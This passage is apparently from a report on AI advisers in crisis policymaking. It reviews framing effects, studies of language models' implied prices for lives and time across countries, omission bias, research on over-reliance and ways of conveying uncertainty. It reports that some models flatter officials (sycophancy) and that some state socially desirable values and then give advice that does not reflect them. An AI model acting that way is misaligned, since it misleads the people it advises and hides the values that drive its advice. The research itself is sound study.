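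A week later SAGE recorded that it was "not possible" to expand laboratory testing to cover Covid-19 alongside flu by the start of the next winter's flu season (*SAGE 6 minutes* (2020)). Birch thinks this sounds like a fact about laboratories but contains a political judgement, because it assumes that the government would not make testing a major national priority. The government later did. The statement was about adding Covid-19 to regular flu testing, and it may have been true given the laboratories and budgets that existed in February, but SAGE did not state that condition. If SAGE had written "not possible without a large new testing programme", ministers could have asked what such a programme would cost.

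### The 600-lives problem

Most people would agree that "draconian" is a loaded word. Wording can change people's choices even when it contains no loaded words at all, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between two programmes:

- 200 people will be saved.
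- There is a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved, and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be saved.

In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group had a different pair:

- 400 people will die.
- There is a one-third chance that nobody will die, and a two-thirds chance that 600 people will die.

Only 22% of the second group chose the first programme. Yet both groups faced the same choice, because saving 200 of the 600 people at risk means that 400 die. Psychologists call this difference in responses a *framing effect*. Tversky and Kahneman attribute it to people's tendency to avoid risks when they think about gains and to take risks when they think about losses.

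Critics object that the two descriptions are not quite equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and some readers may take it to mean *at least* 200. If so, those readers' choices were more reasonable than they look. An adviser can guard against both problems by giving both numbers, such as "200 people will be saved and 400 will die".

In the epidemic example, option A is the biggest gamble, with 3,000 deaths if things go well and 15,000 if they go badly. The table lists losses (deaths) rather than gains (lives saved). If officials react as Tversky and Kahneman's volunteers did, this may make them a little more willing to gamble on A. The adviser could write that C leads to 2,000 expected deaths, 4,000 fewer than A.

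### Exchange rates between lives in language models

A language model may favour some outcomes over others without anyone having chosen or noticed this, whereas a human adviser's values are at least familiar to colleagues. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 models, using 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each description.

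They then fitted a statistical model to the answers. It gives each outcome *x* an average value μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have the same average value, the probability is 50%. If the averages differ by as much as the combined spread in the denominator, it is about 84%.

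The larger models' answers fitted this formula better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples contained a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*.

Such values imply exchange rates. If a model is equally likely to choose to save 10 people in one country or 20 in another, its answers imply that one life in the first country is worth two in the second. Answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that lives in the United States were worth less than lives in China, which were worth less than lives in Pakistan.

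No government could defend using such exchange rates in a crisis, but the model may not apply them in a briefing. Because the test allowed only "A" or "B", the model could not answer that all lives count equally. Asking each question with the options in both orders helps, since a model that always answered "A" would come out as indifferent. But a slight, consistent preference would still produce an exchange rate, even though the same model might treat everyone equally if an official asked it to compare evacuation plans. The low rate of cycles shows that a model's answers are consistent within one format, but not that the exchange rates would stay the same if the question changed.

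### How stable the implied prices are

Later studies of the prices models put on discomfort suggest that such rates can change a lot. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) told six models to act as a user's assistant and decide whether to accept money in return for waiting, walking, hunger or pain. They varied the sum and defined the price as the amount at which the model accepted half the time.

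The price of waiting an extra hour for an appointment ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For an electric shock at half the user's pain tolerance, the price was about €1 for Llama 3.3 and almost €150 for GPT-4o, while Mixtral 8x22B did not accept the shock even for €1,000.

Small changes to the question also changed individual models' prices. When the user asked in the first person, GPT-4o's price for the hour fell from €5.32 to €2.49, while Gemini's rose from €0.20 to €1.19. Asking in Chinese instead of English raised Llama's price from €0.96 to more than €1,000. Some models turned down money even when the wait was zero minutes, so they chose a dominated option.

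A follow-up on newer models, *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), asked five models about an hour's delay and changed only the user's country. Across the five models and 193 countries, the average price was highest for Europeans, at about $12, and lowest for Africans, at $7.50. Mistral Large 3's prices varied by country under two wordings of the question, but under a third it gave every country $25, the highest price the test allowed.

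GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were much steadier, but a model can give the same answer every time and still be far from neutral. Their prices closely followed each country's average income, and GLM-5.2 valued an hour of a European's time at nearly six times an hour of an African's. He and colleagues take no position on whether that is fair, since wages and living costs differ. In a crisis, however, an adviser that priced disruption this way would put the heaviest restrictions on the poorest districts, because it would assign a lower value to their residents' lost time. British officials use one average value of life for everyone to avoid a similar result.

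None of these tests involved lives in an emergency, so they cannot show how much the wording of a question would change the rate at which a model trades deaths against money. They are still a good reason not to let a model set that rate from its own preferences. The wording matters much less if the adviser takes the rate from an official source and names the source.

Models can also share a preference. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, gave three models 5,728 real dilemmas from advice forums on Reddit, such as whether to leave a small town for a city. All three tended to favour options that offered exploration and personal growth over those that offered kindness and connection. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, about 92.5% of choices stayed the same, so order explains little of this preference. Career and friendship problems are very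 different from emergency policy, but the result shows that consulting several models may not correct for the values of one.

### Omission bias

*Omission bias* is a tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. A person with this bias might refuse a vaccine that has a tiny risk of killing their child, even though the disease is more likely to do so. In a crisis, this bias makes people more inclined to wait.

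Cheung, Maier and Lieder found in 2025 that language models showed a stronger omission bias than people did in moral dilemmas. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", whatever the question. Such a model tends to advise against closing schools when asked "Should the government close the schools?" and against keeping them open when asked "Should the government keep the schools open?" An official who asked only one of these questions would not notice that the advice depended on the wording.

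*OMIT the Action* (2026), a newer study of the same bias, notes that the earlier work used only 13 paired scenarios and models from a few developers, and treated every dilemma as a conflict between producing the best outcome and following moral rules. The newer study tests models from more developers and sorts its scenarios with the help of five simulated philosophical viewpoints.

Not everyone would call a preference for inaction a bias. Many people believe that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, and a government may reasonably hesitate to impose a closure that will certainly ruin some businesses. An adviser that consistently gave extra weight to harms the government causes would be applying a value that people could dispute, and it could say so. But answering "no" to both questions about schools is a mistake. Asking the adviser to compare named options, as the epidemic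 table does, avoids yes-or-no questions. Waiting should be one of those options, so that the adviser compares inaction with the rest.

### Agreeing with the official

An adviser may also adjust its description to please the reader, which researchers call *sycophancy* when a language model does it. Suppose an official writes, "I'm inclined to keep things open, but take me through the options." The adviser could leave every number in the table unchanged and still cater to the official's preference, for example by dwelling on the businesses that C would close and mentioning the severe epidemic only at the end.

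Training a model to have admirable values does not necessarily prevent this. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) compared models trained towards particular values with the original models. Those trained towards open-mindedness, justice or personalisation used more empathetic language and validated the user more. The study did not test policy advice, so it does not show how often an AI adviser would distort a list of options. But it suggests that a developer could make an adviser more flattering while trying to make it fairer.

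An adviser should take an official's stated goals into account, because they affect which options are suitable. If the regional government has set a limit on deaths, for example, the adviser should say which options meet it. But an official's preference for one option should not change how the adviser describes it, because the preference doesn't change the likely deaths or the strength of the evidence. One precaution is to have the adviser write its table of options before it sees any message that reveals what the official prefers. The official can still dispute the table, and the adviser should change it if the official offers a new fact.

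### Three standards for an AI adviser

People who ask for a neutral AI adviser may want it to have no values, to declare its values, or to describe the options the same way when asked equivalent questions.

No adviser can be free of values, because someone has to choose which options and harms to include, when to stop counting, and how much evidence is enough. A narrower and more realistic aim, close to Birch's definition of neutrality, is to take no side on politically disputed judgements, such as whether preventing a death is worth £1m or £5m. The adviser can still assume that fewer deaths are better than more, because nobody in the regional government disagrees.

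An AI adviser can declare its values to some extent. Rudner concluded that objectivity requires scientists to be precise about their value judgements, and Birch asks advisers to say openly when they depart from neutrality. An AI adviser can do this well for the choices visible in its briefing, because an official can check the declaration against the table. Its statements about its general values are less reliable. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) studies cases in which models state socially desirable values and then give advice that does not reflect them. An AI adviser may therefore declare that it values all lives equally and still give advice that favours some.

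Developers cannot fully solve this by choosing the values themselves. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) tried to strengthen or weaken one value at a time, such as security, in four models. Other values also shifted, and two changes with similar effects on the intended value could shift the others by very different amounts. A ministry that asked for a more cautious adviser might get one that had also changed in ways it had not requested.

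Giving the same account in response to equivalent questions is the most achievable of the three, at least for the parts that matter most. The adviser's wording can vary, but the options, numbers and thresholds should stay the same whether the official asks about lives saved or deaths, or about closing schools or keeping them open. An ordinary computer program can do the arithmetic, so the wording of the question cannot affect it. The government can fix the baseline, the time horizon and the list of harms before a crisis begins. The language model will still write the explanations, and some will vary, but anyone can check them by asking again in different words.

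A consistent account can still be unfair, as GLM-5.2's prices show, so the adviser also needs to state the choices behind its account. In the epidemic example, it could add a short note under the table: "The table counts deaths and costs over twelve months. It leaves out lost schooling and loneliness. It also leaves out the option of fast testing, because the laboratories need two months to prepare." An official who cares most about schools would then know to ask about lost schooling.

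## What recommendations do to the people who receive them

Suppose the adviser writes a fair table of options A, B and C, then adds the line "Recommendation: B." This gives the head of the regional government less work, but it may also stop them from looking for something the adviser missed. Researchers have measured how such recommendations change people's decisions, mostly in medicine and in online experiments with members of the public.

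### Relying on a machine too much or too little

*Over-reliance* means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) attributes over-reliance mainly to unwarranted trust and under-reliance to unwarranted distrust.

Rejecting a system's correct output can kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

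Making automation more accurate does not stop people from over-relying on it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors from over-reliance when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An official has little reason to keep checking an AI adviser that has been right for twenty days.

*Anchoring* means staying too close to the first answer or number one sees, whether the machine's or one's own. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 69 participants made forecasts about municipal tasks, saw numerical advice and then revised their forecasts. When two AI systems advised them, they gave their own first figure about a third of the weight. Someone who first guessed that a town would need 300 hospital beds, and then saw both systems advise 600, would end at about 500. Whether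 that is too close to the first guess depends on how accurate the guess was.

### Evaluative AI and cognitive forcing

Most decision-support systems recommend an answer and then explain why it is right. The computer scientist Tim Miller calls this "recommend and defend". In 2023 he proposed an alternative, *evaluative AI*, in which the system gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the judgement to the person.

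Miller argues that people naturally reason by forming hypotheses and testing them, and that giving them a single recommended answer makes them fixate on it. Sporsem and colleagues describe his example of a tool for diagnosing skin conditions. The tool filters out unlikely diagnoses, keeps several plausible ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, and lists the evidence for and against each. The doctor chooses which diagnoses to examine and how to weigh the evidence.

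Evaluative AI is similar to conditional advice, since neither tells the reader what to choose. It also demands more effort. Miller recommends it for decisions with serious consequences when the person has time to explore the options, but someone in an acute crisis may not have that time.

*Cognitive forcing* keeps the recommendation but interrupts people before they can accept it automatically, for example by making them commit to a view before they see the machine's. Doctors and pilots already use similar techniques, such as checklists and diagnostic "time-outs". Buçinca and colleagues showed in 2021 that forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). But people found the most effective versions frustrating.

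Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

The kind of question also matters. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI system's plans for writing tasks. Some had to look for hidden assumptions in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental load. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. But participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so officials' opinions of an adviser are a poor guide to which questions it should ask. In the epidemic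 example, the adviser could ask the official just one question: "This table assumes a 25% chance of a severe epidemic. Do you accept that?"

### An experiment in trauma care

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 35 clinicians from six US hospital systems, mostly surgeons and emergency doctors, and gave each of them 12 simulated cases of injured children. In each case, the clinician had to decide quickly, with a life at stake, whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery.

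The researchers based the cases on real patients and chose ones in which at least one of the two decisions was a close call. Clinicians heard a spoken report lasting about a minute and a half, and had 30 seconds after it ended to finish answering. They worked under three conditions:

- in three cases, they had no AI support;
- in three cases, a display gathered the findings as the report mentioned them and highlighted abnormal ones (*synthesis*);
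- in six cases, the same display also showed risk predictions and recommendations when the report ended.

The researchers simulated the AI system so that they could control its mistakes. Of the 12 recommendations each clinician could see, nine were right and three were wrong. The clinicians knew that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

Technical problems spoiled one clinician's answers, leaving 816 decisions by 34 people. With synthesis and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times the odds with no AI support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). At that odds ratio, a clinician who is right 55% of the time alone would be right about 69% of the time with this support.

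The odds with synthesis alone were 1.26 times those with no support, but the interval ran from 0.79 to 1.98, so the difference could easily be chance. Adding recommendations to the synthesis multiplied the odds by 1.44 (0.96 to 2.14), which was also not statistically significant. Neither display made the clinicians slower.

The accuracy figures depend on when clinicians settled on their final answers:

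| AI support | Correct, if chosen during the report | Correct, if chosen after the report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% |
| Synthesis | 55% | 65% |
| Synthesis and recommendation | 64% | 68% |

The 64% is odd because the recommendation appeared only when the report ended. Until then, clinicians in that condition had the same display as those with synthesis alone, who were right 55% of the time. Part of the gap may arise because people who corrected a wrong answer after seeing the recommendation were counted in the other column, but that happened in only 16 decisions. In 134 of the 408 decisions in this condition, clinicians had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. The recommendations therefore probably do not explain the whole improvement. Some of it may be due to chance, or clinicians may have listened more carefully when they expected the system to check their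 answer.

A wrong recommendation appeared in time for 71 decisions. Clinicians still decided correctly in 36 of them, decided wrongly in 34, and ran out of time in one. But in 26 of the 34 wrong decisions, they had chosen the wrong answer before the recommendation appeared. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in only two, and in the other six they gave their first answer after seeing the recommendation.

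Under-reliance was the larger problem. A correct recommendation appeared in time for 203 decisions, but clinicians still got 69 of them wrong. In 51 of those 69, they had chosen the wrong answer earlier and kept it.

Mastrianni and colleagues found that whether the recommendation was correct had no significant effect, but 71 decisions are too few to show that bad advice is harmless. The sample is also too small to settle whether synthesis helps, because the interval runs from a moderate harm to almost a doubling of the odds. The experiment gives fair evidence that synthesis and recommendations together help experts working quickly on questions that have correct answers, when the advice is correct three times out of four. It does not show that recommendations are better than synthesis.

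Eighteen clinicians said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. A junior surgeon thought that with a real patient they might be "more afraid to go against" the system. Few clinicians worried about the synthesis, which the same surgeon expected to be "pretty objective". But a summary can also mislead by stressing the wrong finding. An official may examine the line "Recommendation: B" closely and accept the table above it without question, so leaving out the recommendation does not remove the risk of over-reliance.

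### Explanations and evidence

Making an AI adviser explain its recommendations, an obvious safeguard, has had mixed results. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel to work out. People answered alone, then saw the AI system's answer, then its explanation, and could revise their own answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, even though it had not improved their accuracy.

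A second experiment, with 100 people, used an AI system that was right 60% of the time. Participants without help solved 25% of such puzzles, while those with help solved 54% to 61%. Results did not differ significantly between people who saw the bare answer, an explanation or the probability of each answer.

Explanations did much better in the third experiment, in which 80 people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Those who saw only the AI system's answer were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also saw its written explanation were right 72.5% of the time. They were the only group to beat the system's own accuracy of 60%, but they still corrected fewer than half of its wrong answers.

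Readers can check a verbal argument step by step more easily than a verbal account of a visual pattern. That would fit a finding cited in *AI Watchdog* that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. By this standard, "Our model gives B the highest score" is not a useful explanation, but "B is best unless preventing a death is worth more than £2.67m" is, because anyone can check it by dividing £4bn by 1,500.

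People also check advice more when the evidence is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims. Participants could use each verdict or ask for more research, and they could open the two documents behind the verdict with one click. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. Written explanations made no significant difference to how often they used the verdicts.

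Participants said they had relied on the documents in 68% of decisions, more than on anything else. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside websites. An adviser should therefore put the key passage from a source next to the figure it supports, instead of adding a link that an official in a hurry will probably ignore.

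People can also rely on an explanation instead of reading all the evidence. Among participants without a written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Some participants also found a document more credible because it contained statistics, even though they did not know who had produced them.

### How much evidence people ask for

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested evaluative AI directly. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words, some chosen to mislead, and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group had no help. Three groups saw recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time: one saw them alone, one with explanations, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

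Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The evaluative group took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation. On these measures alone, evaluative AI seems to take more time without any benefit.

But the recommendations had changed how much evidence people needed before they said yes. Benk and Miller measured this threshold as

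*c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)],

where *H* is the share of real themes that people detect, *F* is the share of absent themes that they wrongly report, and Z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. A lower *c* means saying yes on weaker evidence. Someone who detects 84% of real themes and wrongly reports 16% of absent ones has a *c* of 0. Someone with 93% and 31% has a *c* of −0.5. If half the puzzles contain the theme, the first person is right 84% of the time and the second 81%, so accuracy hardly reveals the difference.

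Compared with having no AI support, a plain recommendation lowered the threshold *c* by 0.19, and an explained recommendation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation did not change it significantly. In both groups that received recommendations, the threshold fell further with practice. People who knew more about the task were as susceptible as the rest.

A lower threshold is not always worse. People without AI support were cautious and missed many real themes, so some may have benefited from saying yes more readily. As with Rudner's drugs and belt buckles, the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The danger is that the adviser's recommendations could gradually make an official more willing to order closures, even though no one has decided that weaker evidence should be enough.

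### Time pressure and the order of advice

In the trauma experiment, the recommendation always came last. Mastrianni and colleagues also review three earlier experiments on timing, none of which used experts. Rastogi and colleagues showed people a prediction at the start of the task, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues gave recommendations after people had made a first decision, and those with more time were more willing to switch to the recommended answer. People in a hurry thus seem to stick to the first answer, whether it was the machine's or their own.

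Swaroop and colleagues found that, under time pressure, people who saw the advice before making their own judgement answered faster than people who saw it after, with similar accuracy. Asking people for their own judgement first protects them against bad advice, but it takes time and also makes them resist good advice.

Experts may do best with support throughout a decision. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which airline pilots used two kinds of support. One recommended an airport, and the other continuously supplied relevant information, such as problems at nearby airports. The pilots accepted the continuous support more readily and over-relied on it less, but they decided fastest when they had both.

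Sporsem and colleagues followed a Norwegian hospital that was testing an AI system for predicting cerebral palsy in infants. For ethical reasons, the developers could show clinicians a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on the child's further treatment. Clinicians came to trust the system when they could use a simple graph to compare its prediction with their own assessment. The study covered nine infants, so it provides some evidence about trust but little about accuracy.

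Advice can also correct biases people already have. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested 3,793 British and American adults on four biases, including anchoring and the reluctance to abandon sunk costs. Some saw AI advice automatically, some had to click for it, some saw advice that encouraged reflection, and some received none. AI could reduce bias, but the effect depended on how the advice was presented and which bias was tested.

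### Experts and officials

Most participants in these studies had no special knowledge of the task. Training seems to reduce over-reliance somewhat. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested decisions about tutoring and found that, overall, members of the public over-relied on AI more than trained tutors did, though not when the system gave only its written reasoning.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 university-educated young adults from nine countries. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly, then saw advice from a supposed human analyst or AI system and could change their answer. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. They were nearly twice as likely to change them if they had read that the adviser was thoroughly tested, but testing made little difference to the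 public.

The researchers suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better judgement. But the cadets had also done better in the practice rounds (77% correct against 52%), so they had less reason to change their answers. An AI adviser's developers should still tell officials how well it has performed on the kind of question they face, since some users evidently take notice.

Few experiments have involved policymakers or emergency managers. Research with officials has generally been about whether they trust or accept AI, not whether they decide better with a recommendation than with a summary.

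Christopher Whyte ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals, according to the VCU Wilder School, where he teaches. When an AI system had authority to decide, participants hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence. When it only supported their decisions, they behaved much as people do in a crisis without AI. That is mildly reassuring about AI advisers, but it does not show which kind of advice works best.

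More evidence is coming. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* describes a planned randomised trial with 60 Sri Lankan government officials, half of whom will have access to an AI platform for research evidence. *GenAI* is an experiment on how much Italian policymakers value evidence summaries written with AI. Neither study deals with emergencies.

### When no answer is correct

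*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, found that accuracy is the most common measure in this research. Accuracy works for blood transfusions because doctors who study the records afterwards can usually agree on whether the child needed one. Studying the records could not show whether the regional government should have chosen B or C. An official who values preventing a death at £5m and chooses C has made no mistake, even if the adviser recommended B. If the same official gives in to the adviser and chooses B, a measure of accuracy will not detect any harm.

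This makes it risky to apply the trauma results to choices between harms. A recommendation can help a doctor by adding information about a fact. If the doctor and the system disagree about whether a child is bleeding internally, one of them is wrong, so the doctor has reason to look again. But an official and an adviser who disagree about how much to spend to prevent a death may both understand everything and hold different values. In such choices, recommendations could therefore be much less helpful and still cause anchoring. Even in the trauma experiment, one surgeon objected that "many of these decisions are based on values and not data".

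Reicherts and colleagues studied 21 people assembling a portfolio of investment funds, a task without a single right answer. They compared an AI assistant that recommended funds with one that asked users to write down their own reasoning and then commented on it. The assistant that commented on users' reasoning fitted better into their thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, while the one that recommended funds took less effort to use and gave them more new ideas. Participants split evenly over which they preferred.

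The researchers could compare the outcomes more easily because they had given everyone the same goal, a diversified portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old. An official can also give the adviser a goal. Suppose the head of the regional government would spend £1.5m to prevent a death and is leaning towards C after comparing it only with A. The adviser can correctly say that B has the lowest total loss at that figure and so fits the official's values better. The official can then revise either the choice or the figure.

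Some choices are mistakes whatever one's values. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two index funds, one of which dominated the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was no weaker when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers who were paid to persuade had less effect.

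If people will take a chatbot's advice to choose an option that is worse by any standard, they may well do the same when the option is worse only by their own standards. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes a way to detect this without knowing the right answer. The researchers gave 400 South Korean employees one of two pension recommendations, based on identical information, to test how far their choices would differ with the recommendation. If officials who had the same table chose B or C mainly according to which one the adviser recommended, the adviser's values would be determining their choice.

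### When to make the recommendation

When an official has at least a few minutes, the evidence favours giving the facts and options first, asking for the official's view, and only then making any recommendation. In the trauma experiment, late recommendations rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one. The earlier timing experiments also suggest that hurried people struggle to move away from advice they see first.

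An official who is asked to choose an option first may stick with it, as the clinicians stuck with many of their wrong answers. The adviser could instead start by asking how much the region should spend to prevent a death: less than £0.6m, between £0.6m and £2.7m, or more than £2.7m. It could then say which option follows from the answer, and point out the conflict if the official prefers another. None of these experiments tested that sequence, but the official would still make a first judgement, and the recommendation could be right or wrong by the official's own standard.

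If a dam above a valley may fail within the hour, the adviser should recommend evacuation in its first line. Putting the recommendation first saves time, and hardly anyone would favour waiting, whatever their values.

The adviser must also give its recommendation in time. Clinicians had already moved on in about a third of the decisions for which the trauma system had prepared a recommendation. An official who has announced option A on television will find it much harder to reconsider than one who has only written it down. The adviser should therefore ask when the announcement is due and deliver what it has before then, even if its analysis is incomplete.

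## Conveying uncertainty under time pressure

Some of the numbers an adviser gives before the announcement may be badly wrong. In the epidemic example, the choice between B and C depends heavily on the 25% chance of a severe course. An official with ten minutes cannot examine how the modellers reached that figure, but needs to know how uncertain it is and whether a different figure would change the decision.

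### Four kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty can come from chance, such as whether an infected traveller will go to a crowded wedding on Saturday, or from ignorance of something that already has a definite answer, such as how many residents are infected now. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) points out that people often overlook ignorance about the present. Its example is an official estimate that UK unemployment had fallen by 119,000 over a year, with a margin of error of 96,000 either way.

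The difference matters because a government can reduce ignorance by paying for tests and surveys, but can only prepare for chance. Much of the 25% comes from ignorance, because the infection already has a fatality rate that the modellers don't yet know.

Models can also give different estimates. Suppose three teams put the chance of a severe epidemic at 15%, 20% and 40%. The average is 25%, but an official who hears only the average might think all three teams agreed on it. The modelling chapter (*Chapter 5*) of the UK's technical report on the pandemic recommends using at least three models and, when their results differ, finding out why. Similar estimates can also mislead if the models share an assumption. The same chapter notes that British modellers adapted some of their first Covid-19 models from influenza models.

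Finally, something may happen that nobody has modelled. Birch calls such events "game-changers", and his examples from 2020 include a vaccine, an effective treatment and a more dangerous variant. Modellers could include them only as sudden changes imposed from outside the model at a guessed date. An adviser usually cannot give a useful probability for a game-changer, but it can name the ones that would change the choice.

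### Words, numbers and ranges

An adviser could describe a 25% chance as "unlikely", and some organisations have defined such words. The next table compares the scales used by the US intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
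| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |

A 25% chance is "unlikely" on both scales, but a 40% chance is "unlikely" only on the American one. The difference could matter a great deal here, because the American range includes the 35% at which C overtakes B at the British workplace value.

Readers also ignore the scales. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant. Without guidance, people's ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. Putting the numbers in brackets beside the word raised the overlap to 66%. A link to the full scale, or a note that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, helped much less. In an earlier study of IPCC terms that Wintle and colleagues describe, people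 opened the linked table only one time in eight.

Experienced professionals have this problem too. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean 8 slopes in 100. A possible reason is that even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is high for someone deciding whether to ski there. If so, "likely" expresses both how probable the event is and how worried to be. A crisis adviser could make the same mistake by calling a severe epidemic with a 25% chance of happening "likely" because so many people would die.

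A numerical range can show that an estimate is imprecise, which addresses the usual argument for words, that numbers look more precise than the evidence allows. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* cites an experiment with 1,202 people in which numerical ranges, with or without a word beside them, conveyed NATO's intended meaning better than words alone. The adviser can therefore write "about 25% (the three teams' estimates run from 15% to 40%)" and leave out "unlikely".

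According to GO-Science, SAGE conveyed uncertainty by giving ranges for some quantities, choosing verbs such as "could be" with care, and attaching labels such as "high confidence" to its statements. On 17 September 2020 it told ministers, with "moderate confidence", that its estimates understated how fast the epidemic was growing, because they did not fully reflect the reopening of schools. This was one of the most important statements in the minutes, but a minister could not tell from the label how much faster growth might be, or whether "moderate" was a reason to wait.

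### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Officials and scientists often fear that people will stop trusting an adviser who admits uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read only that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also saw either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure was somewhat uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

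Across the four experiments combined, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and a sentence lowered it by 0.55. A range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number, while a sentence lowered it by 0.21. The results were similar for migration, which divides the British public. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article, neither a range nor the word "estimated" had a significant effect on trust.

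In a survey experiment with 10,519 people, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same for Covid-19 statistics. People may have trusted a number slightly less when it came with a range, but they didn't trust its source less. Older research was less encouraging. In the studies of environmental health risks reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 8% to 20% of people took a range as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence, though more people took it as a sign of the opposite.

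In these experiments, the sentence gave less information than the range, so people may have disliked its vagueness rather than the use of words. Participants also didn't have to decide anything, and most of the figures described the present, not the future. The evidence is still good enough to reject the idea that an adviser must hide a range to keep an official's trust. A small loss of trust in the number may be useful, since readers who learn that a number is uncertain should rely on it less.

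In the experiments, adding only "estimated" or "around" did not make people see a number as more uncertain, so those words are not enough of a warning. Halving or doubling the width of the range also hardly changed how uncertain participants thought the number was. An official may therefore read "between 20% and 30%" and "between 5% and 60%" in much the same way, so the adviser also has to say whether the best option changes within the range.

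### How far to trust a language model's confidence

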